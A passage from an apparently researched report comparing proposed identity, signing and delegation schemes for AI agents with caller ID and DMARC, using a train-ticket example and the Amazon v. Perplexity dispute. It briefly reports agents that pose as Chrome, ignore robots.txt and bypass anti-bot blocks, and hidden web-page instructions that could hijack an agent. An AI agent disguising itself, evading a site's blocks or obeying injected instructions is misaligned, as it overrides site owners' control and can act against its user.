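The revision also removed the percentage tag, "pct", which let owners tighten a policy gradually by asking receivers to apply it to only some of the failing messages. Länge and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade such a policy by sending more mail. If receivers quarantined a random half of the failing messages, a scammer who sent ten to the same patient would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one past the policy (1 − 0.5¹⁰). Herr and Levine removed the tag for a different reason: receivers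 seldom applied it accurately unless the value was 0 or 100. They replaced it with a simple test setting. An owner who turns it on asks receivers to apply the next milder policy, so that reject becomes quarantine and quarantine becomes none.

### Published keys and licensed keys

A US phone company needs the Policy Administrator's approval before it can sign calls. The clinic needs only a domain and access to that domain's DNS entries to sign an email. Nobody checks whether it is a clinic or even a legitimate business.

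Crocker and colleagues chose this design for a system with many millions of domains. They wanted to keep letting strangers write to one another without an introduction, and to avoid depending on certificate authorities. Herr and Levine give similar reasons why DMARC doesn't use S/MIME, an older standard with which individual users sign their mail. They call the burden of distributing its keys a "showstopper" in many cases, and say the long-promised improvements haven't arrived.

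Although email authentication is unlicensed, it gives stronger proof than US caller ID in one respect. The receiver fetches the key from the domain it is checking, so a stranger can't sign as clinic.example without obtaining one of the clinic's keys or interfering with DNS. US phone certificates don't link the signer to the number in this way. An attacker who can forge DNS answers can make a false message appear aligned, but domain owners can reduce this risk by signing their DNS records too.

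Because email authentication is open to anyone, the scammer at attacker.example joined on the same terms as the clinic. Email has no equivalent of the Governance Authority to withdraw the scammer's DKIM key. Much like a mail provider, an airline that accepted self-published agent IDs could establish which domain an agent came from but would have to judge for itself whether to trust that domain.

Mail providers make that judgement partly by tracking how each domain has behaved. Kitterman expected a domain's reputation to be more accurate than that of a server's internet address, because domains tend to stay the same for longer. DMARC helps by letting a provider base a domain's reputation only on messages that pass its check. However, a newly registered domain has no reputation, and a scammer who has ruined one domain's reputation can register another domain.

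## How the proposed IDs for AI agents would work

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for a single ticket from Leeds to London on Friday morning, for under £80. A company at assistant.example runs the assistant, and the railway sells tickets at rail.example. The railway may want to know whose assistant is contacting it, whether the traveller asked for the ticket, and whom to contact if something goes wrong. No proposal covers all three, because each attaches an identity to something different: the model, one running copy of it, the company that runs it, or the traveller.

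### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. Thousands of travellers may use the same assistant at once to deal with a railway, and one traveller's instance can misbehave while the rest work normally. If the railway could tell instances apart, it could block only the faulty one.

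The ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string with one part for the system and one for the instance, so the traveller's might be `railhelper-2.1:7f3a90`. The attributes can be any information relevant to the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three: a system card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests; a database of incidents involving the system; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

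The deployer would assign the IDs, since it can see when a new session starts. If the traveller closes the session and reopens it the next day, the instance keeps its ID, because its history still affects its behaviour. If the traveller has the assistant redo an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the original. If somebody trains the system further, it gets a new system identifier, because the training can change how it behaves.

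Anyone can copy a string, so the ID also needs protection. An attacker might alter it on its way to the railway, forge one in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest using the encryption that websites already have against alteration and the deployer's digital signature against forgery. Attaching a genuine ID to a different agent resembles copying a genuine caller ID token onto another call. To stop it, the deployer has to bind the ID to the particular message. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that binds statements about a piece of content's origin to that content.

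An ID that withstands all three attacks can still be wrong if the deployer filled it in badly. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card. A deployer can also miss a link between instances. If a user pastes the text of an old session into a new one, the new instance has no recorded ancestor. Somebody who runs an agent on their own computer has no deployer to issue an ID. A free automated service might issue one instead, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates, but Chan and colleagues leave the details to others.

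The proposal calls for limited experiments, mainly where agents spend money or contact people, and for services to stay open to agents without IDs. It is a framework that doesn't specify a message format, so two companies could follow it and still be unable to read each other's IDs.

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, describes a fuller record called an agent card. It could list the agent's tools, permissions and goals, along with its user, its developers and the company supplying its computing power. A full card would help an investigator, but it would reveal a good deal about the user to every shop the agent visits. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest matching the detail to the risk, and buying an £80 train ticket probably justifies very little.

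### Who answers for the agent, and who has inspected it

No one can sue an instance of an AI agent, so *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identity binding as a separate job. Somebody first authenticates a person or company, then links that identity to the agent or to something the agent did. The link can cover several parties. If an employee uses an agent at work, the employee, the manager who reviews its actions and the employer may all be partly responsible.

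The railway needn't see the traveller's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for good reason, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the agent could prove only that some real person is responsible for it. Signed caller ID does much the same at levels A and B. Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds.

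Certification covers an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, or whether it deletes sensitive information after use. An auditor, the deployer or the user makes these claims in a certificate, which a business such as a railway reads before dealing with the agent. The business has to check that the claims are true and that the certificate belongs to that agent. Chan and colleagues list the second check as an open research question. They also ask when a certificate should expire, since claims about an agent's future behaviour can go out of date as it keeps running.

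A certificate can even mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Presumably a seal that was easy to get appealed most to sites with something to hide. Identity binding and certification are both still research directions, and neither has an agreed format.

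### Signing each web request

The IETF is working on the narrower problem of how an automated program can prove to a website who operates it. Websites currently rely on weak clues. A program names itself in the "User-Agent" line of each request, but it can give any name there. Operators also publish lists of the internet addresses they use, but many rent those addresses from cloud companies, so it can be hard to tell whose traffic an address carries. If operators and websites use shared passwords, each pair needs its own, which is the drawback Thomas found in 1974.

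Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that the operator sign every request. Their protocol, known as Web Bot Auth, applies an existing standard for signing selected parts of a web request. When the assistant looks up trains, it might send this (with invented values, and line breaks added for reading):

```
GET /trains/leeds/london HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
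Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1788273000;expires=1788273060;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k3J9xQ...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address under which the operator publishes its keys |
| @authority | The signature covers the website's name, rail.example |
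| @method and @path | It also covers the action (GET, which fetches a page) and the page |
| "signature-agent" | It also covers the operator's address |
| created and expires | The signature is valid for sixty seconds |
| keyid | A fingerprint of the public key, calculated from the key itself |
| tag | The signature follows the Web Bot Auth rules |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed location, here https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. This is much like DKIM, except that the key is on a website and not in DNS. When the request arrives, the railway's software does the following:

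1. It reads the three signature lines and confirms that the tag is correct.
2. It looks for a stored key that matches both the operator's address and the fingerprint. If it has none, it can fetch the operator's file, but it must not follow a redirect to another address.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the key.
4. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired.
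5. It applies the railway's own policy for assistant.example, which might be to allow searches but no more than ten a second.

The second step has to match the address as well as the fingerprint. Suppose a scammer has visited the railway before as attacker.example, so the railway has stored the scammer's key. The scammer then signs a request with that key but puts assistant.example in the Signature-Agent line. If the software searched by fingerprint alone, it would find the stored key, verify the signature and attribute the request to assistant.example. DMARC guards against the same trick in email by comparing the domain that passed authentication with the domain in the From line.

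Jonathan Hoyland raised a related worry at a meeting in November 2025, that anyone can publish another party's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Under the current draft, somebody who did this still couldn't sign anything without the private key. They couldn't take credit for the assistant's requests either, because each signature covers the address of the operator it names. Meunier and Major also recommend that operators use every key in the key file to sign it, which shows that each key's holder agreed to have it listed there.

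The draft lets an operator sign only the website's name and the operator's address, which is much less than the signature in the example covers. Such a signature works for any page and any action on that site until it expires, and anyone who gets a copy can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, whereas the recommended limit for a caller ID token is 60 seconds.

The signature in the example doesn't cover the body of a request either. This hardly matters for a search, but when the assistant places the order, the body would normally contain the passenger's name and the chosen train. To protect these details, the operator has to add a hash of the body and sign that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and hashing would force programs to hold each body in memory before sending it.

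If the checks succeed, the railway knows that somebody with a key published by assistant.example signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again at another. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

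Under the proposal, websites also shouldn't infer much from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, and they may come from people or programs. A website that can't fetch the operator's keys should record the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid", since the operator's server may be down.

Web Bot Auth deliberately does not identify the traveller. Meunier and Major warn that a key belonging to one person would let websites track that person. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* rules out both authenticating the user behind an agent and tracking bots' reputations. It covers only websites meant for people, so if the railway sold tickets through an interface built for other programs, the assistant's purchase there would fall outside the group's work.

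According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* (2025), the group started on 23 October 2025 and planned to submit an authentication standard for approval by the end of April 2026. At the November meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first. The group did not adopt the current draft until 1 September 2026, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Several public implementations exist, but the draft is still a working document and can change.

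Rescorla has since co-written a proposal for an alternative, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). It describes a system that lets a website separate wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. That may be enough for a railway that only wants to keep its site from being overwhelmed, but an anonymous system wouldn't help it settle a dispute over a ticket.

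### Cards and registries

A web address tells the railway very little about the assistant. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would let the operator publish a description in a standard form. The assistant's card might include these entries:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| client_name | Rail Helper | A name for people to read |
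| contacts | mailto:help@assistant.example | Where to complain |
| trigger | fetcher | A user asked for the visit; the alternative is "crawler", a program scanning on its own |
| purpose | ticket purchases | What the operator does with the data it collects |
| rate-expectation | avg=1rps;max=5rps | One request a second on average, five at most |
| rfc9309-compliance | true | The operator claims to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells bots which pages to avoid |

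The operator writes all of this itself, so a company that copies whole websites could call its program a fetcher. Almost every field is also optional. The card is mainly useful with honest operators, since it gives the railway an address to write to and a stated limit to compare with the traffic it sees. It is much narrower than the agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed, and it has no defined fields for test results, permissions or the user.

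The railway could use a registry to find operators in advance. In this draft, a registry is a plain text list whose entries are mostly web addresses that lead to a card or a key file. Anyone can publish one on an ordinary file server, and its owner may restrict who can read it. An entry has no field for who checked the operator or how, so the railway can rely on the list only as far as it has reason to trust whoever compiled it. Unlike the Robocall Mitigation Database, a registry has no legal force.

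Guerreiro and colleagues revised the draft on 27 October 2026. The working group hasn't adopted it, and the text still contains "TODO" notes where the formats for purpose and request rates should go.

### Showing that the traveller gave permission

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a named principal has allowed an agent to do certain things. Most designs start from OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read somebody's calendar. If the traveller has an account with the railway, OAuth would work roughly like this:

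1. The assistant sends the traveller to the railway's login page.
2. The traveller logs in and approves the permission the assistant wants, such as buying tickets.
3. The railway gives the assistant a token that covers only that permission, usually for a limited time.
4. The assistant sends the token with its order. It never learns the traveller's password.

The railway issues this token and later checks it, so it doesn't need to trust an outsider. But the token works only with the railway. As Chan and colleagues point out, it can't be used to connect an agent's actions at different services, or to connect a sub-agent with the agent that created it.

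An ordinary token may also not show that an agent is involved, and the purchase then looks like the traveller's own in the railway's records. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by letting a token name the person in one field, "sub", and whoever is acting for that person in another, "act".

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes three tokens. The first identifies the traveller and comes from an identity provider, such as the company whose account the traveller uses to log in to other sites. The second identifies and describes the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and states what this agent may do for this traveller, and until when. The railway checks that all three are genuine and belong together.

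People rarely phrase instructions as permissions, though. Software can enforce "under £80" but not "something reasonable", which is too vague. South and colleagues suggest translating plain-language instructions into structured rules that somebody can review, but the traveller would have to notice any mistakes in the translation.

The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its 2025 review of the field, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, found that existing standards work reasonably well for agents inside a single organisation but leave gaps when agents cross between organisations, work while the user is away, or hand tasks to other agents. It also warned that users who face constant approval requests will start approving them without reading them.

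NIST's concept paper of February 2026 is at an earlier stage and doesn't define a credential of its own. It names OAuth and the OpenID login standard among the candidates for its demonstration project, and asks how an agent might prove its authority for a particular action.

### Paying, with proof of consent

Payment companies have a more specific need, because a customer who disputes a charge can often get the money back. Two protocols from autumn 2025 each address a different part of this problem.

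Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check that Visa has approved an agent. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and it uses the same signing standard as Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests and includes a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. The merchant gets the agent's public key from a directory that Visa runs. The agent can also send details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer. The agent needs Visa's approval, much as a phone company needs the Policy Administrator's, so having a web address that anyone could register is not enough.

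Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the buyer's consent, which it records in signed statements called mandates. In the version Google published in September 2025, the procedure depends on whether the buyer is present for the purchase.

If the traveller is present, the railway first signs the contents of the basket (the 08:15 on Friday, one adult, £74). The assistant shows this to the traveller, who signs it with a key on their phone. This creates a cart mandate, which commits the railway and the traveller to the same train and price. If the traveller will be asleep when cheap tickets go on sale, they sign an intent mandate beforehand. It sets conditions, such as the route, the day, the £80 limit and an expiry time, and the assistant may buy a ticket that meets them. A further mandate records for the payment network that an agent took part and whether the traveller was present.

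A cart mandate is the strongest evidence of consent in any of these designs, because it covers the actual purchase. An intent mandate is weaker, because the traveller signs it before knowing which ticket the agent will buy. But it makes the agent more useful, since people hand over a task partly to avoid approving each step.

### Identity without a central issuer

Most of these designs depend on a domain name, a login provider or a card network. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a central registrar for agents, because people can copy or retire them in moments, on platforms that don't trust one another.

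The proposed IDs use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which are names that a holder creates from a public key. Looking up a DID returns a document containing that key, generally stored on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single party controls. To check an agent, the railway would choose a message, have the agent sign it, and check the signature with the public key.

The DID is one layer of what they call the ABCD framework:

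- **Algorithmic fingerprint**: a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), with details such as its version;
- **Behavioural fingerprint**: measurements over a period, such as how fast the agent responds and how often it refuses a request;
- **Cryptographic identity**: the DID and its key;
- **Delegation**: the DID of the agent's human owner, with limits such as a maximum purchase and an end date.

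The behavioural layer is meant to catch an owner who registers an approved model and then runs a different one. The hash alone can't reveal this, because the agent supplies it and the railway never sees the weights. Ramil and colleagues therefore compare the agent's behaviour with its documentation. In their example, the documented response time is at most 200 milliseconds, but the time measured over thirty days is 220, so the system raises a flag.

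Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a busy computer could cause the same delay, so the flag is only a reason to investigate. A substitute model with similar speed and refusal rates might raise no flag. Special chips can attest to which software is running, but the researchers left these out so the framework would work on ordinary computers.

The framework also depends on outside vouching more than Ramil and colleagues suggest. They criticise an earlier design for relying on issuers to attest to an agent's model, yet their own algorithmic layer includes an issuer's signature. The owner's DID needs outside vouching too, because it proves that somebody holds a key but doesn't identify them. If the railway wanted to find that person after a dispute, someone would have to have checked their identity at the start, so the framework still needs identity binding. Ramil and colleagues assume that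 attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at almost no cost. The framework is an academic proposal from October 2026, and no standards body has taken it up.

### One ticket through all the layers

The table compares the proposals, using the railway as the party that relies on the identity.

| Proposal | What it names | Who vouches | Who checks | Nearest phone or email counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
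| Instance ID | One instance and its system | The deployer | The railway, or an investigator later | The code in a caller ID token that shows where a call began |
| Identity binding | The person or company that answers for the agent | Whoever authenticated them | The railway, or an intermediary on its behalf | The customer records behind an A or B attestation |
| Certification | A property of one agent | An auditor, the deployer or the user | The railway | None close |
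| Web Bot Auth | The operator, by web address | The operator itself | The railway, or a firm that filters its traffic | DKIM |
| Card and registry | The operator | The operator writes the card; the registry's owner picks the entries | The railway | The Robocall Mitigation Database, without its legal force |
| Delegation token | The principal and, in some designs, the agent | The railway or a login provider | The railway | The DKIM key that a clinic gives to a mailing firm |
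| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent | Visa | The railway | A phone company's signing certificate |
| AP2 mandate | The principal and a purchase | The traveller, by signing | The railway and the payment companies | None close; caller ID and DMARC don't record consent |
| ABCD framework | The model, the agent and its owner | The holders of the keys, and outside issuers | The railway | DKIM for the key; nothing for the model |

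Suppose the railway and the assistant's operator used all of these except the ABCD framework. On Wednesday night, the traveller signs an intent mandate for a one-way Friday morning ticket under £80. Overnight, the assistant buys a £74 ticket for the 08:15. On Thursday, the traveller's meeting moves to the afternoon, and the traveller learns that the ticket is non-refundable. They say they would never have agreed to that and dispute the charge.

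The railway starts with its web logs. The signature on the order shows that it came from assistant.example, and the card gives an email address for complaints. Neither shows which of the operator's thousands of sessions placed the order, or for whom.

The instance ID identifies the session, so the operator can find its record of the conversation, if it kept one. The railway can't see that record and has to rely on the operator's account of what the traveller typed. If the operator doesn't reply, identity binding gives the railway a legal person to pursue, but that person may be responsible for the agent without being at fault for this purchase.

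The delegation token shows that the traveller let the assistant buy tickets from the railway. It covers both a £74 ticket and a £14 one, and it contains nothing about refunds. The agent's key is in Visa's directory, which shows that Visa had approved the agent. Visa gave that approval before the purchase, so it can't show whether the agent chose sensibly that night or whether hidden instructions on a web page steered it.

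The mandate is the only record of what the traveller wanted, and the ticket meets every condition in it: route, day, time and price. The traveller didn't think to mention refunds, and the assistant didn't ask. Every signature in the chain is valid, but the parties still disagree about who should pay the £74.

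## Who gains from signing and who pays

The train-ticket example assumed that the railway and the assistant's operator had both adopted nearly every proposal. In practice each has a reason to wait for the other, because the operator gains nothing from signing until websites check signatures, and a website gains little from checking until many of its visitors sign. Phone companies and domain owners started in the same position, and many are still there.

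### Why each side waits

A phone company that signs calls needs software, a certificate, and staff to decide which attestation level each customer should get. The industry also has to fund the Governance Authority. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as the patient who doesn't lose money to a fake bank, and the patient's phone company, which gets better data for deciding what to block. The signing company gains only if its own customers notice a difference, for instance because more patients answer when the clinic calls.

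Domain owners keep more of the benefit. Nobody charges a fee for publishing an SPF list or a DKIM key, so the main cost is the staff time spent finding forgotten senders. Once these records are published, scammers find it harder to impersonate the domain when targeting the owner's customers, and mail providers have better reason to deliver the owner's genuine mail.

A simple rule describes the sender's decision in both systems. It pays to sign if

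b × s > c

A sender gains from signing when s × b > c, where b is the yearly value of signing to the sender if every receiver checked, s is the share of receivers that check, and c is the yearly cost. Suppose signing would be worth £10,000 a year to a clinic's phone company if every receiver checked, and costs £3,000 a year. The company should sign once more than 30% of receivers check. If only 10% check, it would spend £3,000 to gain £1,000.

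The trouble is that s depends on what other senders do. Take an invented market of equal-sized phone companies, all with b at £10,000 but with different costs:

- 20% of them can sign for £1,000 a year;
- 30% would pay £3,000;
- 30% would pay £4,500;
- 20%, with old equipment, would pay £9,000.

If receivers invest in checking only when they see signed calls, so that the share that check in one year equals the share of companies that signed the year before, the result depends on how many receivers check at the start.

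| Starting point | Year | Receivers that check | What signing is worth | Companies that sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% check | 1 | 25% | £2,500 | 20% |
| | 2 | 20% | £2,000 | 20% |
| 35% check | 1 | 35% | £3,500 | 50% |
| | 2 | 50% | £5,000 | 80% |
| | 3 | 80% | £8,000 | 80% |

In the first market, signing is stuck at 20% because only the companies with the lowest costs sign, and they send too few signed calls to make signing worthwhile for anyone else. The second market started just ten points higher, but each group that signed made signing worthwhile for the next, until only the companies with old equipment were left. Those companies would lose £1,000 a year by signing even if 80% of receivers checked, so they won't sign unless somebody lowers their costs or forces them to.

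Real companies don't fit this pattern so neatly. A regulator or a very large receiver can change a company's incentives by penalising senders who don't sign. The incentive to sign also depends on what share of the receivers a company deals with check signatures. A large carrier that mostly exchanges calls with other large carriers may find that nearly all of them check, while a small rural company may find that hardly any do. Signing can therefore become widespread in one part of a market while remaining rare in another.

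### Just over half of calls arrive signed

In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, has published these figures every month since April 2021, and this was the highest share so far. By its count, only about a third of calls (33.8%) had an A, the one level at which the signer vouches for the number. Another 5.7% had a B and 8.0% had a C. The three shares don't add up to 54.8%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the gap.

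The growth is recent. The share fell to an eighteen-month low of 38.0% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), and was 44.5% by February, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). The rise of almost 17 points in eleven months came after the FCC began requiring companies to sign with their own certificates. So although it looks more like tipping than like a stuck market, it isn't good evidence that adoption has started to lead to further adoption.

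TransNexus counts calls that its customers, several hundred phone companies, received from other companies. This excludes calls that stay inside one carrier's network. TransNexus also checks for signatures on arrival, so a call that lost its signature on the way counts as unsigned. More than 54.8% of these calls may therefore have been signed when they left.

Another vendor's figures show how uneven adoption is. TNS (2024), which sells call analytics to carriers, reported that 85% of traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in 2023. It reported 85% again for 2025, against 17.5% for smaller carriers' traffic. The large carriers seem to have tipped and then levelled off, while the smaller ones are roughly where the stuck market was. Seth Walton, a general manager at TNS, attributes the gap to money, saying that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus".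 TNS has an interest in drawing attention to the gap because it wants smaller carriers to buy more, but the explanation fits the model, since a small company spreads the cost of new equipment over fewer calls.

Counting companies gives a much lower figure for signing than counting calls. Nearly 2,000 companies have permission to sign, while about 11,000 appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The ratio is 18%, but it isn't an adoption rate, because a company needs permission only if it plans to sign, whereas it must be in the database if it wants other companies to accept its calls. The database therefore includes resellers with no network of their own, foreign companies that send calls to the United States, and operators of older networks that can't carry a signature. Many of these may lawfully certify that they limit robocalls in other ways. Companies also differ in size, so a few large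 carriers can sign a large share of all calls while thousands of small firms sign none.

A company with permission to sign calls doesn't necessarily sign them. In February 2026, TransNexus' customers received signed calls from 1,557 companies, several hundred fewer than had permission at the end of 2025. Some of the others may not have been signing, and some may not have sent calls to any TransNexus customer.

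### Why DMARC figures vary so much

Estimates of DMARC adoption range from about 1% to nearly half of domains, partly because adoption has grown. In 2015, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues reported in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* that 1.1% of more than 700,000 mail servers specified a DMARC policy. Hu and Wang found in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* that 5.1% of the million most popular web domains had DMARC entries in early 2018. By 2025, EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, counted entries at just under half of 1.8 million leading domains.

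EasyDMARC also found that only 7.7% of those domains had a policy of reject. The two figures are far apart because, in the model, c is close to zero for publishing a policy of none and much larger for moving to reject, which requires searching for forgotten senders. The 7.7% leaves out domains with a policy of quarantine, so it somewhat understates enforcement.

Estimates of adoption also depend on the sample. DMARC is more common among large companies than among all registered domains, many of which have never been used to send mail. Counting domains also gives a different result from counting messages. Durumeric and colleagues found that Gmail could authenticate 94% of incoming messages with SPF or DKIM, although fewer than half of the most popular domains had published an SPF list.

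Suppose a small country has 1,000 domains. Ten belong to large organisations that send 90% of the country's mail, and all ten have a DMARC policy of reject. Of the other 990, 200 publish a DMARC policy and 50 of those enforce it. An analyst could correctly report that 21% of domains publish DMARC, that 6% enforce it, or that about 90% of mail comes from domains that enforce it. The last figure is the most useful for measuring how much genuine mail DMARC covers. The 6% figure is more useful for assessing the risk of forgery, because a scammer can choose any of the 940 unprotected domains.

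### One agent in thirty signs its requests

Agents are at a much earlier stage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined thirty prominent AI agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its web requests. Seven of the thirty publish a stable User-Agent string and the internet addresses they use, so that websites can recognise them. Six use a string like that of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes them look like people. For 21 of the thirty, the index found no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI.

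These figures count products and rest mostly on what companies disclose, so an agent with no documented policy might still identify itself. Nobody seems to have published the share of agents' requests that arrive signed, which would be comparable to TransNexus' figure. The index also came out months before the IETF's working group adopted its draft for signing requests, so the one-in-thirty figure can't be used to judge that standard.

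Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to signing agent traffic. An agent's operator can publish a key cheaply and without anyone's approval, while a small phone company may have to buy new equipment to sign calls. If operators still don't sign, it is more likely because few websites reward a signature and some would use it to block the agent.

Websites already block many programs that identify themselves. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) recounts that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Many of these crawlers collect pages to train AI models. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers such as Google's.

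Search engines' crawlers and AI companies' crawlers both identify themselves, but they differ in how many visitors they send to the websites they read. According to Cloudflare's data from mid-2025, Google's crawler read about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to one for Anthropic's. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking, so it has a commercial interest in these figures, and a shopping agent differs from a crawler because it brings a customer who wants to buy something. Still, the comparison shows that being recognisable helps a program only when the website's owner wants it there.

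Some website owners don't want shopping assistants either. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported in November 2025 that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information for a user. Amazon could write that rule because OpenAI's program identifies itself. Such rules are only requests, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that agents acting for a user often ignore them. One agent in the index, Browser Use, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems by browsing "like a human".

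### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that did not identify itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All the requests to Amazon come from the browser on the user's own computer. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

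*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's version of what happened next. Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Comet was presenting itself as Chrome, and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the assistant. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that bypassed the block. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

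The case has gone back and forth since:

- **9 March 2026:** a district judge granted an injunction against Comet, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports.
- **17 March:** the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the injunction on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).
- **4 August:** the Ninth Circuit threw the injunction out.
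- **10 September:** the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon to stop Comet, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.
- **21 September:** Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

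The August ruling depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user does the accessing, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In theory, that puts the shopper at legal risk as well as the company that made the browser.

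Amazon's case for identification is partly about security. Kaba argues that a store can't manage the risks from an agent it can't see, and cites reports that hidden instructions on web pages could hijack Comet. He also complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Amazon also argues that a business that buys from others on a customer's behalf should do so openly and accept a seller's refusal. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes Amazon's comparison with food-delivery apps and restaurants.

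Perplexity replies that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so a customer who may shop at Amazon may send software to do it, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to stifle rivals, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

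*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, makes a fuller case for the user's side. Many Amazon searches return products that sellers have paid to promote, and an agent can skip these. Other browsers, including Vivaldi and Brave, also present themselves as Chrome much of the time, because websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise. If a store could dictate which software its customers use, a website could use the same reasoning against browsers that block advertisements. Rescorla accepts that hidden instructions are a real danger, but doubts that they are worse for Amazon than the security holes in ordinary browsers.

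Amazon has good reason to want to know when software is acting for a customer, and Perplexity's argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions doesn't answer that concern. A person with power of attorney also inherits permissions, and still has to say whom they represent. But Amazon's terms, as Cooley notes, require agents to identify themselves and also restrict them to the public parts of the site, so an assistant that complied could look at products but could not log in and buy one. Amazon has also asked Perplexity to remove Amazon's store from Comet altogether. If Perplexity had signed every request, Amazon would not have had to work to detect Comet, and would presumably have blocked it sooner.

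### When a signature gets an agent blocked

The threshold model needs another term for agents. Suppose some of the websites that check signatures use them to block. Call their share h, weighted by how much business the agent does with them, and let L be what the operator would lose each year if every website did the same. It now pays to sign if

s × [(1 − h) × b − h × L] > c

Suppose b is £10,000, L is £40,000 and c is £1,000. If a tenth of checking websites block, the part in square brackets is £9,000 − £4,000 = £5,000, and the operator should sign once a fifth of websites check. If a quarter of them block, it is £7,500 − £10,000 = −£2,500. Each additional website that checks then makes signing worse for the operator, which is the reverse of the process that tipped the phone market. Cheaper software won't help, because signing would lose money even if it were free.

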